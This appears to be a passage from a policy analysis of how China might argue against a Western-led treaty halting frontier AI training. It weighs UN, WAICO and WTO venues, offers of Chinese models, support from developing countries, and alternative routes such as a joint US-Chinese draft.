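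**Models that members already have.** The obvious remark to quote here would be Mao Ning's that AI "should not be owned by major countries", which the Global Times printed in June. Guo, the Chinese government's spokesperson, went further on 15 September, calling AI the shared product of all humanity's wisdom and a precious asset. That sentence is in the Chinese text of his answer but missing from Xinhua's English report. The poorest countries, which have no prospect of training a frontier model, would have the most reason to listen to this argument.

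This would be the hardest charge to answer. The cap would restrict only future models, so American companies could keep selling models far above it while no other member could train a competitor. Under the draft, other members could use those models only if the owners agreed. Qiao Guanhua made a similar charge about nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1971. The allies could answer it by retiring models above the cap or by guaranteeing every member access to them on equal terms. It would be awkward for China to make this charge because its companies also have models above the cap, but it could reply that anyone may download many of them.

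### Where Beijing would make its case

**The UN General Assembly** gives every member one vote and cannot bind any of them, so it suits a government that wants to show how many countries support its position. The level of support would depend on the wording. China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which left out nearly everything contentious, had 143 sponsors. In December 2021, a Chinese resolution criticising undue restrictions on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries won fewer than 80 votes, with more than 50 against. A resolution that attacked the halt directly would probably do about as well as the 2021 one. A milder resolution, saying that all countries should take part in any decision to limit AI, could do far better, and Western governments would find it embarrassing to oppose.

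They could reply that the UN has no treaty negotiation where they could raise the matter. Magliveras writes that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty and that its current initiatives cannot produce binding rules.

WAICO would let China propose an alternative as well as complain. For example, members could agree to accept one another's safety tests, so that a Chinese model rejected in Europe could still be sold in Africa.

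China could not dictate this alone. Under the voting rules that Magliveras describes, members must first seek consensus, and if they fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would make a quorum and as few as 17 could pass a proposal. No single country, including China, would have a veto. The organisation can start work after only three ratifications, but a condemnation from three countries would have little influence.

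A challenge under trade law would be slow, and its value would be mostly rhetorical. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit export bans and discrimination between members, and China filed a complaint under them in December 2022 against the American chip controls. The allies would invoke the exception for essential security interests. The US government says each government may judge for itself when that exception applies, but a WTO panel rejected this view in 2019 in a case between Ukraine and Russia.

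Even a clear Chinese victory at the WTO might change little, because the organization's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The allies would also point out that the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case in 2014 against China's limits on rare-earth exports.

**Offers of Chinese models** would damage the halt more than any of these. If members stopped training and China continued, only China's models would keep improving. A government outside the coalition could download one for free and run it without Washington's permission. Each country that accepted would have less reason to join the halt, and companies in member countries would start asking why they had to use older technology.

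The obstacle is hardware. A model that serves millions of people needs many more than 16 advanced chips, and the embargo would stop members from selling them to outsiders. China would have to supply chips as well, though its own companies are short of them. It could offer access over the internet instead, but its customers would then depend on Beijing in the way it warns them not to depend on Washington.

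### How much support the charge could win

Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran would almost certainly back China, since they are already under American sanctions and would expect little from the allies. China could also cite a text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the group's leaders want international regulation of AI to keep "a balance between development and security", and a halt lasting decades would be hard to describe as balanced. India might well oppose the halt, but for its own reasons, since it did not sponsor China's 2024 resolution and would be unlikely to follow Beijing's lead.

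Both sides would most value the support of countries like Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. All four helped found WAICO and have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. They would probably support a demand for a seat at the negotiations, but it is much less certain that they would refuse to join the halt, because members would get chips and countries that refused could face sanctions.

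Washington could lose countries' support by making them choose between AI partnerships. In August a reporter asked Lin about a planned American letter to countries that had signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". The letter would reportedly tell them that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". Lin replied that every country had the right to choose its partners. If the allies excluded WAICO's members from the halt, they would confirm the charge that they were forming an exclusive group, and would leave about 37 countries outside an agreement that every country needs to join.

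China would have little trouble getting its message reported. In July, Botswana's government newspaper printed a Xinhua article that presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South". Foreign journalists sometimes sharpen the message. The headlines of South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026) turned Xi's "solo performance" line into a statement against monopoly. Coverage does not show agreement, however, and a newspaper may reprint Xinhua only to fill space.

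American restraint would do the most to limit the charge. Listeners would find it hard to believe that Washington wanted to dominate AI if they could see American companies shutting down their largest training runs under foreign inspection. If the halt followed a disaster that an AI system had plainly caused, many governments would also care less about who had drafted its terms. China's 2025 rare-earth controls would weaken its standing to complain about supply chains, though a country that had just lost its chip supply might give this little weight.

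### Two other ways to begin

The allies could avoid much of this by starting with either the joint American and Chinese draft that MIRI has in mind or a negotiation open to all UN members.

| Accusation | Western-led halt | Joint US-Chinese draft | UN negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China had no say in the terms | True | Lapses | Lapses |
| Smaller countries had no say | True of most | True, and China shares the blame | Mostly lapses |
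| A bloc is using chips to coerce others | Largely true | Lapses for China, survives for outsiders | Lapses only if the Security Council authorises the embargo |
| Inspections favour Washington | True | Lapses, though both powers gain an advantage over everyone else | Depends on who controls the inspectors |
| An open-weight ban protects closed American companies | True in effect | Survives, but Beijing would have agreed to it | Survives |
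| The strongest keep their existing models | True | True of both powers | Survives unless the text requires sharing or retirement |

A joint draft would remove China's best arguments because China would have helped write the terms. MIRI suggests reaching that point in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and later negotiate limits. The incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither side has promised to announce its training runs.

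Other countries would then make the accusation of monopoly. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would hold vetoes over rules for everyone, and India or Brazil could quote Mao Ning's line about major countries against Beijing. China could reduce the problem by demanding council seats for developing countries, which the draft allows, though each extra veto would slow decisions.

A UN negotiation would best address the complaint about exclusion, but it would be slow, as the long wait for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty suggests. A halt needs to take effect before developers train the models it is supposed to prevent.

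The Security Council could act much faster and could make an embargo binding on every country. Either the United States or China could veto it, so the two would need to reach an understanding first. The quickest route through the UN would therefore probably begin with private talks between Washington and Beijing, which other members would resent for the same reason China resented the Moscow talks in 1963.

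None of these starts would deal with existing models, so negotiators would have to settle that point separately. A cap that left those models in use would favour the countries that already had the best ones, whoever wrote the text.

### Would China accept any enforceable ceiling?

Some would argue that careful drafting is wasted because Beijing would reject any limit that others could enforce. Chinese officials have not endorsed a limit on what models may do, their regulators put innovation first, and the Initiative calls for a "gradual approach" and respect for each country's own policies.

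Enforcement might trouble Chinese officials more than the cap would. Under the MIRI draft, American officials could interview Chinese researchers, and other members would offer asylum to any who reported secret work. The council could require devices for switching off Chinese chips. A country that left the agreement would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip factories. The present Chinese leadership seems very unlikely to agree to these terms, and Washington would dislike most of them too. On this view, Beijing would already have decided to refuse, and the charge of hegemony would give it a respectable reason.

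The opposing view is that China has published the best arguments against its own refusal. The most obvious example is the Initiative's clause on human control, in the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for real answers from the whole world. Guo's September call for prompt safeguards, which Xinhua reported, also supports this view.

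A Chinese diplomat could reply that "control" means good regulation and that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. The texts are general enough to allow that answer, and so are Guo's remarks. When a reporter asked how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons, he promised in the published answer to prevent misuse but did not mention such weapons. Quoting these statements would not bind Beijing, but could make a flat refusal harder for it to defend to the developing countries it has courted with the same documents.

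The quotations would carry little weight if Washington presented them with a finished Western treaty. They would be more useful at the start of a negotiation, when Washington could ask Beijing to propose the level of danger at which training should stop, and offer to apply the same level to American companies. China could still decline, but it would then be refusing to apply its own principle on equal terms, and could no longer cite an American text as the reason.
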